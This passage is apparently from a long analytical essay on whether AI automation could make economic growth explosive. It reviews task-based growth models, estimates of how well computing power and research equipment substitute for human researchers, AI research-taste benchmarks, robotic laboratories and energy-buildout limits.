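The 3 percent is the growth rate of total output. The next table shows the shortcut's results for other values. In the central case, the shortcut gives 0.98 and the full formula gives 0.95.

| Automation rate | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
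|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% (half of ChatGPT's estimate) | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 1.7% (ChatGPT's estimate) | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.30 |
| 2.55% (one and a half times) | 1.11 | 1.38 | 1.87 |

Growth eventually explodes wherever the measure is above one. In the centre of the table, raising σ from 0.30 to 0.32 would be enough for this to happen. Halving the automation rate would reduce long-run growth from 19 percent to 1.3 percent.

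The historical record rules out part of the table. Labour-augmenting productivity, which covers everything that makes an hour of work produce more, has grown by 2.3 percent a year since 1950. In the model, this growth is the sum of automation's contribution (the automation rate divided by 1 − σ) and all other progress. If the other progress was not negative, automation contributed at most 2.3 percent, and the measure is at most (0.5 + 2.3)/3 = 0.93. It could be higher only if people had become worse at their tasks for seven decades, or if something else had reduced growth by as much, such as capital and labour ending up in less productive firms. On past patterns alone, growth probably doesn't explode in this model. It explodes if AI automates work faster than earlier technology did, which the critics expect.

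### Faster automation

A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor argues that AI broke the historical trend about a decade ago, when it moved from single tasks to learning that carries over between tasks. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of an effect. The blogger expects robots as capable as a typical worker by around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. He argues that by then the remaining weak links will be things like energy instead of human work, and σ will no longer matter.

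The last point is correct within the model, since the elasticity between human and automated tasks does not matter when no human tasks are left. The date is much harder to defend. People did 19 percent of tasks in 2023, by ChatGPT's estimate. To bring that down to 1 percent by 2040, machines would have to take over about 17 percent of the remaining tasks each year, ten times the rate since 1950 and four times the rate in the computer industry. The post's forecast is based on AI's rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks and the assumption that physical work will follow. The post cites two research systems for robot dexterity, which is weak evidence that machines will replace people across the economy within four years.

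Older simulations show how much the speed matters. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* takes an earlier model by Davidson and permanently caps the share of tasks AI can do. With a cap of 80 percent, growth of world output still peaks at 44 percent a year and stays above 10 percent from 2038 to 2052. With a cap of 20 percent, it never exceeds 6 percent. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, the research institute Epoch AI reports that bottlenecks slowed growth less in its own simulations than it had expected.

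These results are compatible with a σ of 0.3. Suppose people do every task until machines become infinitely productive at 80 percent of them, and all workers then move to the other 20 percent. Each remaining task now has five times as many workers, and output rises tenfold. A tenfold rise is 18 percent growth a year if it takes 14 years, and 3 percent if it takes 75. Weak links cap the total gain from partial automation, but the cap can be high, and whether growth is explosive depends on how quickly machines take over the tasks.

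Jones expects the takeover to be slow. He argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. He also co-wrote Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which includes much faster automation, with growth reaching 15 percent by 2030 in the extreme case. Jones has been a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, on leave from Stanford, according to the author's note in 冷眸's *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his article. The March draft with Tonetti predates that job.

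### Coey's critique

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as an account of past growth but doubts that it will persuade anyone who expects AI to be different. He notes that a growth economist ten years ago would have known its building blocks. Coey was writing in March about an earlier draft. He proposes extensions but doesn't build them, and concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model". Jones and Tonetti's equations give some idea of what several of his proposals would do.

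One objection is that the model uses a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, whereas real firms have strong reasons to aim research at whatever is holding them back. But firms had the same reasons in the past, so the measured automation rate already includes the results of their efforts. Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms on average automate the tasks with high labour costs first. The objection would change the forecast only if AI made research easier to aim.

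Coey also notes that the model does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI can speed up its own improvement only by raising output, which increases the research budget. The model by Davidson and colleagues has separate research sectors for software and chips and produces much faster growth when machines do the software research.

His proposal to add digital workers, AI systems that accumulate through investment and work alongside people, would change less than it seems. Jones and Tonetti show that adding a new way of doing a task has the same effect as raising the productivity of machines or people at that task. Digital workers would relieve a weak link only by doing tasks that still require people, so the disagreement is again about how soon machines can do those tasks.

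The spillover exponent is more promising ground. Coey thinks that AI may raise it by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. If φ rose from −2 to −1, the measure of increasing returns in the private-business calibration would go from 0.95 to 1.43, and growth would eventually explode. The wait would be long. Jones and Tonetti approximate the date of infinite income as

1/((measure − 1) × initial growth) = 1/(0.43 × 0.02) = 116 years

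The same formula gives 23 years for the computer calibration, but the full model gives nearly 40, so even 116 years is probably too short. Stronger spillovers alone would change the forecast for 2060 very little.

Coey's last objection concerns what counts as human work. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, and better computers don't make people more skilled at the tasks they keep. Jones and Tonetti defend this by asking how much better today's graduates are than those of 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer. Coey replies, in effect, that people do have computers, and that many use AI to help with the tasks they still do. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by only 0.5 percent a year, a figure they base on what they call introspection. If tools raised that rate to 2 percent, the measure of increasing returns would be 1.45. Even if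 some tasks always needed a person, long-run growth would be 2 percent instead of 0.2, because people would keep getting better at the tasks that limit output.

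## Can machines replace researchers? The evidence

The forecasts so far make different assumptions about how much equipment or computing power would make up for the loss of a researcher. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between research tasks at 0.3, while Korinek and Suh set it at one, and neither pair took the figure from data on research. Two sets of data bear directly on the question, one covering fifty years of American research and the other covering the budgets of four AI companies.

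### Fifty years of American research

Growiec and colleagues needed three series for 1968 to 2019: research capital, researchers and new ideas. For research capital, they took official figures for private and public research investment, removed inflation and added up the investment year by year:

research capital this year = 85% of last year's stock + this year's investment

The 15 percent annual loss is a conventional figure, though some estimates exceed 30 percent. The choice matters little, because the stock's long-run growth rate differs by only about one percentage point between a loss of zero and one of 40 percent.

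They counted researchers using the occupations that people report in the monthly US labour survey. Their definition of a researcher is loose. In the main text it covers health professionals, including dentists and pharmacists, but the appendix describes a narrower baseline of scientists, engineers, and mathematical and computer workers. They used new patent applications as a measure of new ideas.

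| Series, 1968–2019 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| Research capital | 3.4% |
| New patent applications | 3.2% |
| Patents in force | 2.4% |
| Researchers | 2.1% |

Patent applications grew much faster than the number of researchers and almost as fast as research capital. A model with researchers as the only input can match this only if 1 percent more researchers produce 1.43 percent more patents, and even then it fits the data badly.

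Growiec and colleagues estimate the elasticity by combining the idea production function with an equation for how laboratories divide their spending between capital and staff. When two inputs are hard to substitute, the scarcer one takes a growing share of spending. The team had no reliable data on these shares, so they used the wider economy's capital weight of one third and calculated the price of research capital from interest rates and depreciation.

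The same figures have more than one possible explanation. A laboratory may buy more equipment per researcher because equipment replaces people easily, or because equipment has become less productive and the laboratory needs more of it. The estimated elasticity of substitution therefore depends on what one assumes about productivity. Six versions of the model include research capital and estimate the elasticity rather than fixing it, with results from 0.74 to 2.53. Only two of the six rule out an elasticity of one.

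The headline range of 0.7 to 0.8 comes from those two versions. Their typical error in the predicted number of patents is about 5 percent, compared with 10 to 14 percent for the other four. They fit better because they let the productivity of research capital follow a wave, which falls until the early 1980s, rises until the 2000s and then levels off. Growiec and colleagues point out that the rise coincides with the arrival of computers in laboratories. Computers may explain the rise, but there was only one surge in patenting, and a wave fitted to it would improve the match whatever caused it.

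### Scarce equipment or harder ideas

Growiec and colleagues conclude that ideas have not become harder to find. Instead, the research capital needed to find them "has become scarce". This is surprising, because research capital grew faster than the number of researchers. The shortage appears only after adjusting for productivity. In the first of the two preferred versions, researchers became 1.1 percent more productive each year, and research capital became 1.6 percent less productive on average:

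effective researchers: 2.1 + 1.1 = 3.2 percent a year

effective research capital: 3.4 − 1.6 = 1.8 percent a year

These productivity trends are inferred by finding the values that make the equations fit the patent data, so the claim of scarcity depends on how well patents measure ideas.

Patents have the advantage of recording inventions directly, whereas economy-wide productivity also changes for reasons unrelated to research. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of American productivity growth between 1997 and 2015 came from sales shifting towards firms with high profit margins. Productivity can also fall from one year to the next, which nobody takes as a sign that ideas were lost. But firms may simply have become more willing to patent, and a patent for a minor variation counts as much as one for a breakthrough. Growiec and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

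They therefore repeat the exercise with productivity growth as the measure of ideas. The best-fitting versions put the elasticity at about 0.6, which supports the finding that researchers and research capital are poor substitutes. But ideas now get harder to find, with researchers becoming 2.5 percent less productive each year and research capital 2.9 to 3.5 percent. By the same arithmetic as before, effective research labour shrinks by 0.4 percent a year, while effective capital changes by between −0.1 and +0.5 percent, so capital no longer falls behind.

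A third measure, highly cited patents, gives elasticities of roughly 0.5 to 0.8, though those data end in 2009. The result that the elasticity is below one is therefore fairly consistent across measures of ideas, but the claim that equipment is scarce and ideas are not does not hold when productivity is the measure.

Part of the disagreement with Bloom and colleagues is about definitions. New patents per researcher rose by 1.1 percent a year. But if one first divides new patents by the patents already in force, the figure per researcher fell by 1.3 percent a year. New patents did grow faster than the stock, by 0.8 percentage points a year, but the number of researchers grew by 2.1 percent. A spillover exponent φ between zero and one produces exactly this pattern. If patents in force stand for the stock of ideas, Jones's equation gives

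φ = (3.2 − 2.1)/2.4 = 0.46

Adding research capital with a weight of one third lowers it:

φ = (3.2 − ⅓ × 3.4 − ⅔ × 2.1)/2.4 = 0.28

Some of the gain attributed to existing knowledge in the simpler equation may come from research capital instead. The calculation is rough because patents, unlike knowledge, expire, but both results lie between the −2 from aggregate data and the 0.8 from computer chips.

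### What the capital series contains

Growiec and colleagues describe research capital as telescopes, particle colliders and computing facilities, but their data do not match that description. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Private Domestic Investment* (2026) lists their private investment series, Y006RC, as research and development under "intellectual property products". National accountants treat a year's research as an investment in knowledge, valued largely at what it cost to carry out. They count laboratory machines bought that year separately, as equipment.

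Labour accounts for about 70 percent of research spending, according to US National Science Foundation data cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). If the investment series has a similar mix, most of this "research capital" consists of the salaries of earlier researchers. The estimated elasticity may then describe how well past research can replace present researchers, which has more to do with spillovers than with machines.

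This weakens the best evidence that research needs machines as a separate input. Even so, modern biology and astronomy probably can't do without instruments, and a researchers-only model describes both fields poorly. But the figure of 0.7 to 0.8 does not measure how well a centrifuge or a computer replaces a scientist.

### From complements to substitutes

If the estimated elasticity of 0.75 is right and capital has a weight of one third, unlimited research capital would raise the flow of ideas by a factor of (3/2)³, or about 3.4, with the same number of researchers. Both inputs would be essential, so a model without research capital would leave out something that limits discovery. This does not establish that research can never run on machines alone.

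The elasticity describes machines that could not do researchers' thinking, so that conclusion does not follow. Growiec argues that automation first makes people and machines worse substitutes for each other, then better ones. An observatory in 1900 employed people to do arithmetic, and a calculating machine could replace them. Once machines did all the arithmetic, the remaining staff chose what to observe and interpreted the results. A cheaper calculator could not replace them, so the elasticity between people and machines had fallen. If machines also learn to choose and interpret, either people or machines can do every task, and the elasticity rises above one.

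Tadepalli's model has a simpler version of the switch. People and computing power are complements up to a certain level of automation, and beyond that level their contributions add together. The next table applies his equation to a company with enough computing power to do the work of 99 researchers for every person it employs, with an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | Research output (people alone = 1) | Gain from doubling computing power |
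|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.5% |
| 90% | 55 | 29% |
| 99% | 100 | 98% |
| 100% | 100 | 99% |

An economist who measured the elasticity of substitution between people and computing power would find 0.5 at both 50 and 90 percent automation. The economist could not tell from either measurement that the two become perfect substitutes at 99 percent. This switch happens closer to full automation when the company has more computing power.

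American data for 1968 to 2019 come from the early part of this process. They are good evidence about a world in which people do the essential thinking, where Growiec finds that growth dies out without research machines, but they provide almost no evidence about full automation.

### Computing power and researchers in AI companies

AI research is a useful case because chips already do nearly all the physical work of an experiment. Whether it can speed itself up depends on how well more thinking can make up for a fixed supply of chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

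Whitfill and Wu collected wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and computing power for each company and year, 27 observations in all. They looked at how much more computing power companies used per researcher as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate of this elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which makes computing power and researchers good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced the amount of computing power with the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the company's largest models. They did this because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so realistic experiments need more computing power as AI models grow. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional thinking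 is useless without additional experiments.

Both estimates use the fact that these companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, but the first measures the price of a unit of computing and the second the price of a full-size experiment. If computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages while the largest models come to need a hundred times as much of it, a full-size experiment becomes ten times more expensive. By the first measure, companies shifted their spending towards something that was getting cheaper, as they would if it could replace researchers. By the second, they spent more on something that was getting more expensive, as they would if they could not do without it.

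The data are too thin to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of the computing power used to train models, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". The second version accounts for 98 percent of the variation in computing power per researcher, but a close fit was almost guaranteed because the computing power used for training appears on both sides of the equation.

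The first estimate, 2.58, is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It drops to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate chip prices differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 falls below one, which is the dividing line in their theory. With an elasticity above one, AI research could accelerate on a fixed supply of chips if ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. Below one, the same acceleration would require φ to exceed one, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

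*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls their findings inconclusive and proposes better tests. Ideally, an AI company would assign random amounts of staff and computing power to its teams and compare their progress. That would be expensive, but a company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

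Later models have had to assume a value for the elasticity. Tadepalli uses 0.61, taken from a model by Epoch AI, and allows anything from 0 to 0.83. In his simulations, learning the true value would remove only 2 percent of the uncertainty about an intelligence explosion, while learning how fast AI becomes more efficient would remove 45 percent. The 2 percent figure offers limited reassurance because his model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which is the possible shortage Whitfill and Wu were studying.

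### Choosing which experiment to run

A newer kind of study directly measures whether better thinking saves computing power. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and human experts the same eight AI research problems, such as selecting data to train a language model. The experts and models could only propose experiments and interpret the results. A separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt could use one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, for up to 40 hours.

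At least two of the 24 recruited experts attempted each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept the best human result for comparison. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, made 2.3 times as much progress per hour of chip time, meaning it typically needed less than half the computing power to match a given result. The size of this advantage is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. The model cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

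This result counts against the view that thinking cannot replace experiments at all. If the elasticity were zero, a better researcher would need as much chip time as a worse one. In these runs, better choices made up for more than half of the chip time. The runs were small laboratories under full automation, where one machine planned the work, another wrote the code and a chip carried it out.

The experiments were very small, however. Each fit on one chip for less than two days, far less computing than it takes to train a company's largest model, so the size problem that divides Whitfill and Wu's estimates remains. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick, easily checked results. And the speed-up depends on the measure. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how quickly they reached them, has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn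 put their faster trend into a well-known forecasting model, the estimated chance of a singularity driven by better research judgement alone rises from 51 to 88 percent, though they call this substitution naive.

The experts and models also worked on problems chosen for them. Deciding what to work on is a separate skill, and AI seems to be worse at it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong opinions. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, not far above the 50 percent expected by chance, while people agreed an estimated 77 percent of the time. The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. Still, an AI that designed excellent experiments but picked unimportant problems would leave people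 with the essential task of choosing what to study.

### Experiments that need hands

Outside computing, a research project also involves growing cells, mixing chemicals and waiting for results. Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the earlier sections) applies Baumol's argument to such projects in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). Research steps that are hard to improve become bottlenecks and limit how much AI can add to the production of ideas, as Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) summarise his point in *Bridging Distant Ideas*.

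A research project might spend 40 percent of its time on thinking and 60 percent on laboratory work, with each stage waiting for the one before. If AI made the thinking instantaneous, the laboratory could finish 1.7 times as many projects. If people still did the thinking but robots made the physical work three times as fast, the result would be the same. Both changes together would allow five times as many projects, far more than the 2.8 times found by multiplying the separate gains. Each change makes the other more valuable, so a forecast that includes only one will miss most of the effect.

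Scientists' reports suggest that thinking is now speeding up faster than testing. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines data on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of specialised scientific AI models and a survey of 637 American and British researchers. On average, the researchers said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. In a 45-hour week, that is enough to do about 18 percent more work. This gain is worthwhile but small compared with the multiples in the growth models.

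Nearly half of the researchers reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards physical experiments and checking results. Codreanu told Gamble that the tasks AI does less well still hold discovery back. We would expect the backlog to grow if research machines, or the people who operate them, were in short supply. The reported backlog is therefore better evidence for scarce research capital than the patent data, although it rests on researchers' impressions and not a count of experiments.

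Usage records also show that scientists use AI mainly for desk work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. After about a third of requests, the scientists asked for the answer to be clarified, checked or revised. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions and, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), shows that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, not on the problems they call hardest. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each studied their own products, so a finding that these products help less with hard problems deserves more trust than the reported time savings.

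As research output grows, it may also become less adventurous. Codreanu and colleagues report a shift towards safer questions. Bazzichi and colleagues suggest one reason, using a model of competing firms. In the model, AI makes it easier to combine distant ideas, but it also helps rivals make a firm's invention obsolete sooner, so the firm has less reason to attempt something radical. Beyond a certain level of automation, firms can therefore turn to smaller improvements. Bazzichi and colleagues also cite a study of papers published since 1980, in which scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5 percent. If machines multiply papers or patents faster than useful ideas, counting papers or patents will overstate how well machines replace researchers.

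Robotic laboratories address the physical bottleneck. In 2020, chemists at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days. The robot moved between ordinary laboratory instruments, and a search algorithm used the results so far to choose each new batch of mixtures. The laboratory was thus both mechanised and automated, but the automation was narrow, since the chemists had chosen the problem and the ten quantities that the algorithm could vary.

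Interpreting results can be harder than producing them. In 2023, A-Lab's team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California announced that their robotic laboratory had made 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They mainly criticized the software that identified the products, not the robots that mixed and heated the powders.

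## How much the assumption changes growth over five, twenty and a hundred years

The evidence does not settle how well machines can replace researchers. The assumption made about this hardly changes a forecast to 2030, because extra research takes decades to change an economy. Over fifty years, forecast growth can be 6 percent or more than 20 percent, depending on the assumption.

### Growth to 2030

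Korinek and colleagues model the American economy up to 2030 under three scenarios, without assigning them probabilities. In all three, AI takes over or assists with a growing share of cognitive work. The scenarios differ mainly in how much AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it raises productivity on each task. None includes rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why the model stops at 2030.

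| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with its path without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth (2.0% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Stock of ideas compared with its path without AI | +0.07% | +0.20% | +0.61% |
| Growth of the stock of ideas (1.67% without AI) | 1.69% | 1.76% | 2.02% |

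Research spends a share of GDP, as in the lab-equipment model, so AI speeds up research only by making the economy larger. The idea production function is

Ȧ = ν·R·A^φ, or Ȧ/A = ν·R/A^(1−φ)

where R is research spending. Korinek and colleagues set 1 − φ at 2.86. They start from the 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues estimated, which measures ideas by economy-wide productivity and research by the number of researchers. Multiplying by labour's 60 percent share of income converts this to ideas that make workers more productive. They then add one, because wages rise over time and a given amount of goods pays for fewer researchers.

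On the extreme path, GDP and the research budget are both 32 percent above their no-AI levels by 2030. A budget 32 percent larger raises the growth of ideas only from 1.67 to about 2.2 percent a year, and the budget increase is much smaller for most of the period, so the stock of ideas ends up only 0.6 percent higher. If a fixed number of people did all the research without AI's help, the stock of ideas would be no higher than its no-AI level. The choice between these two assumptions about research accounts for roughly a third of a percentage point of the 15.4 percent growth rate.

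The effect builds up slowly. If the research budget stayed 32 percent above its no-AI path, the equation implies 2.3 percent more ideas after five years, 6.5 percent after twenty and 10 percent after a hundred. The model becomes implausible over a hundred years, because keeping ideas growing at 1.67 percent a year without AI would require research spending to grow 2.8 percentage points a year faster than GDP. Research would go from 3.5 percent of GDP today to more than half after a century.

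Korinek and colleagues call their innovation effects "likely a lower bound". In the model, new ideas make people more productive but do not help machines take over more tasks or do them better. The scenarios set AI's progress in advance, including any gains from AI that improves itself. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, the extreme scenario would probably require such self-improving AI. The 15.4 percent therefore already includes automated AI research, through the assumption about how good AI becomes. The 0.6 percent measures only the effect of a larger budget on research in general.

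More than one economist who reviewed a draft argued that the model may underestimate how much AI speeds up technological progress, and Anthropic lists this criticism as unresolved. The objection has force because the result depends on tying research to GDP. If AI instead multiplied research effort by ten at the start of 2027, the same equation would put the stock of ideas 32 percent above its no-AI path by 2030, rather than 0.6 percent. A tenfold increase would require an enormous change in how laboratories work, given that scientists now report saving about seven hours a week.

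### How easily the economy can add machines

The supply of machines matters far more than the research assumption by 2030. Korinek and colleagues describe the supply with an elasticity, the percentage by which the capital stock expands when the rental price of capital is 1 percent higher. They set it to 3 and also test other values. The table shows their results for the extreme scenario in 2030, each compared with the path without AI.

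| Elasticity of capital supply | GDP | Capital stock | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +21% | +34% | −9% |
| 3 (their choice) | +32% | +56% | +10% |
| 6 | +37% | +67% | +18% |
| Unlimited | +43% | +82% | +30% |

The first and last rows differ by 22 percentage points of GDP, about 36 times the effect of the extra research on the stock of ideas. When capital is scarce because machines are hard to add, their owners can charge more for them, and wages fall below the level they would have reached without AI.

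Korinek and colleagues admit that 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They defend it by arguing that automated cognitive work needs mostly computing equipment, which companies finance on a world market and install within a year or two. The argument is reasonable for chips but less so for the power stations that supply their electricity.

### Twenty to a hundred years

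The worked economy from the earlier sections, with its 30 percent saving and 5 percent wear, can show what happens later. Suppose that machines can now do every essential task in production, so software grows with the machine stock:

S = A·K/3.29

growth of the machine stock = 0.30·A/(A + 3.29) − 0.05

Knowledge, A, starts at 1. The factor 3.29 gives each machine as much software on the first day as people supplied before, so growth starts at 2 percent. Growth approaches 25 percent as knowledge accumulates.

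First, let people carry out all experiments by hand, with programs doing the thinking. The number of hands limits research to 0.02 new ideas a year. After 20 years, knowledge has reached 1.4, and the machine stock is growing by

0.30 × 1.4/(1.4 + 3.29) − 0.05 = 0.04, or 4 percent a year

If machines also do the experiments and have all the software they can use, they produce 0.0261·K ideas a year, the same rate as in the earlier example. After 20 years, knowledge reaches about 4.05 and the machine stock is growing by 11.6 percent a year.

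This comparison gives research machines a head start. They produce 0.086 ideas in the first year, more than four times as many as the human hands, because the formula gives laboratories unlimited software while factories are still short of it. If software is equally scarce in both, research machines also start at 0.02 ideas a year:

Ȧ = 0.0261·K·A/(A + 3.29)

The table gives the growth rate of the machine stock in all three cases. It is an illustration and not a forecast.

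| Years after production is automated | Research by hand | Research machines, software scarce at first | Research machines, unlimited software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 20 | 4.0% | 5.1% | 11.6% |
| 50 | 6.3% | 21% | 25% |
| 100 | 9.3% | 25% | 25% |

After 20 years, research machines add either one percentage point to growth or nearly eight, depending on how much software laboratories have at the start. After 50 years, output is 14 times its initial level if people do the research, about 235 times if machines do it but laboratories start short of software, and about 6,400 times if machines do it and laboratories always have enough software.

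All three economies have the same long-run growth rate, as Growiec's argument requires. But with research by hand, growth takes more than 750 years to reach 20 percent and about 4,700 years to reach 24. The economy would run into physical limits first. If energy use rises in step with output, it matches the energy in the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface after roughly 49 years with unlimited research software, 63 years if software is scarce at first and 117 years with research by hand. With research by hand, growth is still only about 10 percent by then, far below the long-run rate.

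When new ideas are harder to find, growth rises more slowly and research machines take longer to make a large difference. Suppose each doubling of knowledge cuts the number of ideas from a given research effort to a quarter (φ = −2). After 20 years, growth is 3.5 percent with research by hand and 6.6 percent with research machines that have unlimited software. After 50 years, the figures are 4.8 and 13 percent.

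The weakest assumption is how much software the machines have when production becomes automated. If each machine had ten times as much as in the example, growth would start at 17.6 percent. With a hundred times as much, it would start at 24 percent, and research machines could add only one more percentage point. An economy whose AI systems can already do every job well may be close to the second case. The table fits better if the first machines can do every job, but most of them badly.

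### Equal growth rates, unequal incomes

Two economies that end up with the same growth rate can remain very unequal. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, works this out for countries that adopt AI at different times. Growth in the leading country rises from 2 to 18 percent over a 15-year transition. A poorer country gets the same boost of 16 percentage points ten years later. Compared with what it would have earned without the delay, its income ends up lower by a factor of

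e^(0.16 × 10) = 4.95

Nothing in the model closes that gap. The same reasoning applies to research. In the example economy, growth heads toward 25 percent in both versions with research machines, but it gets there later in the one with scarce software. By year 50, that version is about 27 times poorer than the other.

Latham-Proença takes the 18 percent from Korinek and Suh's scenarios and explains what it requires. Each unit of machines produces half a unit of output a year, 10 percent of machines wear out, and people invest 56 percent of output:

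0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.18

If 25 percent of output is invested and 5 percent of machines wear out each year, growth of 18 percent a year would require 0.92 units of annual output per unit of machines. He has no credible estimate of this ratio for an economy of robots, mines and data centres, so he treats 18 percent as a benchmark and lets users of his calculator choose any rate from 10 to 30 percent.

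Incomplete automation can lower growth as much as a less productive machine stock. In his calculator, growth ends at 12.1 percent if machines take over three quarters of the tasks that people now do, and at 7.7 percent if they take over half. The model assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, so weak links would lower these figures. He also warns that a constant final growth rate may be the wrong assumption if automated research makes growth explosive.

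### The time it takes to build power stations

A sector-by-sector calculation from 2026 estimates how fast the American economy could grow if robots and AI replaced every worker but production techniques stayed exactly as they are today. It uses official tables of what 71 sectors buy from one another and what equipment each needs. Because the calculation excludes new technology, the choice between human and machine researchers doesn't affect the result.

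With the right mix of industries, such an economy could double about every 1.3 years, or every year if its machines ran day and night. This is much faster than the worked economy because everything above today's level of consumption goes into making more machines. The present economy produces many consumer goods and services and relatively little machinery and metal, so it would first have to change its mix of industries.

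Machinery and metal production can double within months. Energy is the slowest to double of the sectors that matter most for growth, because power stations need a lot of capital and energy production is already a large part of the economy. It could not double within the first two years even if people reinvested everything beyond today's consumption. The table shows how long each doubling would take if new equipment worked as soon as someone paid for it.

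| Energy output compared with today | Machines used as much as now | Machines running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

With an average delay of half a year between paying for equipment and using it, and with half of output saved, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even if machines run day and night. With a one-year delay and a saving rate of 30 percent, it takes 6.7 years. Saving more than about 70 percent does not shorten the time further, because the industries that make machines cannot expand any faster. Scrapping houses and shops for their materials would shorten it by a few months at most.

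These times are optimistic because they assume a planner who knows what every sector needs and directs all investment accordingly, without permits, disputes or failed projects. They also assume that robots do every job competently from the first day. In the worked economy, at the opposite extreme, machines start with so little software that growth is only 2.5 percent after five years of research by people.

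The two are compatible. If machines are competent from the start, energy and construction determine how fast the economy grows for the first five to eight years, and better research adds little. If the machines still need much improvement, growth depends on how quickly research can improve them. In both cases, growth in the first few years would be a poor guide to whether research machines matter in the long run.

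### Research and investment in GATE

Most of the models so far fix the saving rate and the share of output that goes to research. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of the world economy, lets both respond to AI's progress. Each year, an imaginary planner divides output among consumption, computer chips, research on chips, research on software and all other capital. The planner tries to maximize the value of people's consumption over time, giving less weight to the distant future.

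Research on chips follows Jones's equation with money in place of researchers:

Ḣ/H = θ·I^λ / H^(1−φ)

H is how much computation a dollar of chips buys, I is research spending and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra spending raises research output. Software has its own version of the equation. Better software improves every existing chip, while better chip design improves only newly built ones.

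Since only money enters the equation, it does not matter whether people or machines do the research. Epoch AI considers this increasingly appropriate as AI takes over innovation, and suggests that anyone who expects human researchers to remain a bottleneck should lower λ. This conveniently reduces the dispute about research capital to one number, but a constant λ cannot describe research that depends on people today and no longer does in ten years.

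In GATE, investment gets more expensive as it speeds up. Under the values Epoch AI considers, the extra cost of expanding the chip supply rises faster than the square of the pace, partly because a chip factory takes about two years to build. Chips also lose around 30 percent of their value each year. Hardware and software each have a maximum efficiency, and waste heat caps total computing power. Users can also assume that investors undervalue research, since companies rarely capture all the benefits of their discoveries. Research spending then falls, and automation comes later.

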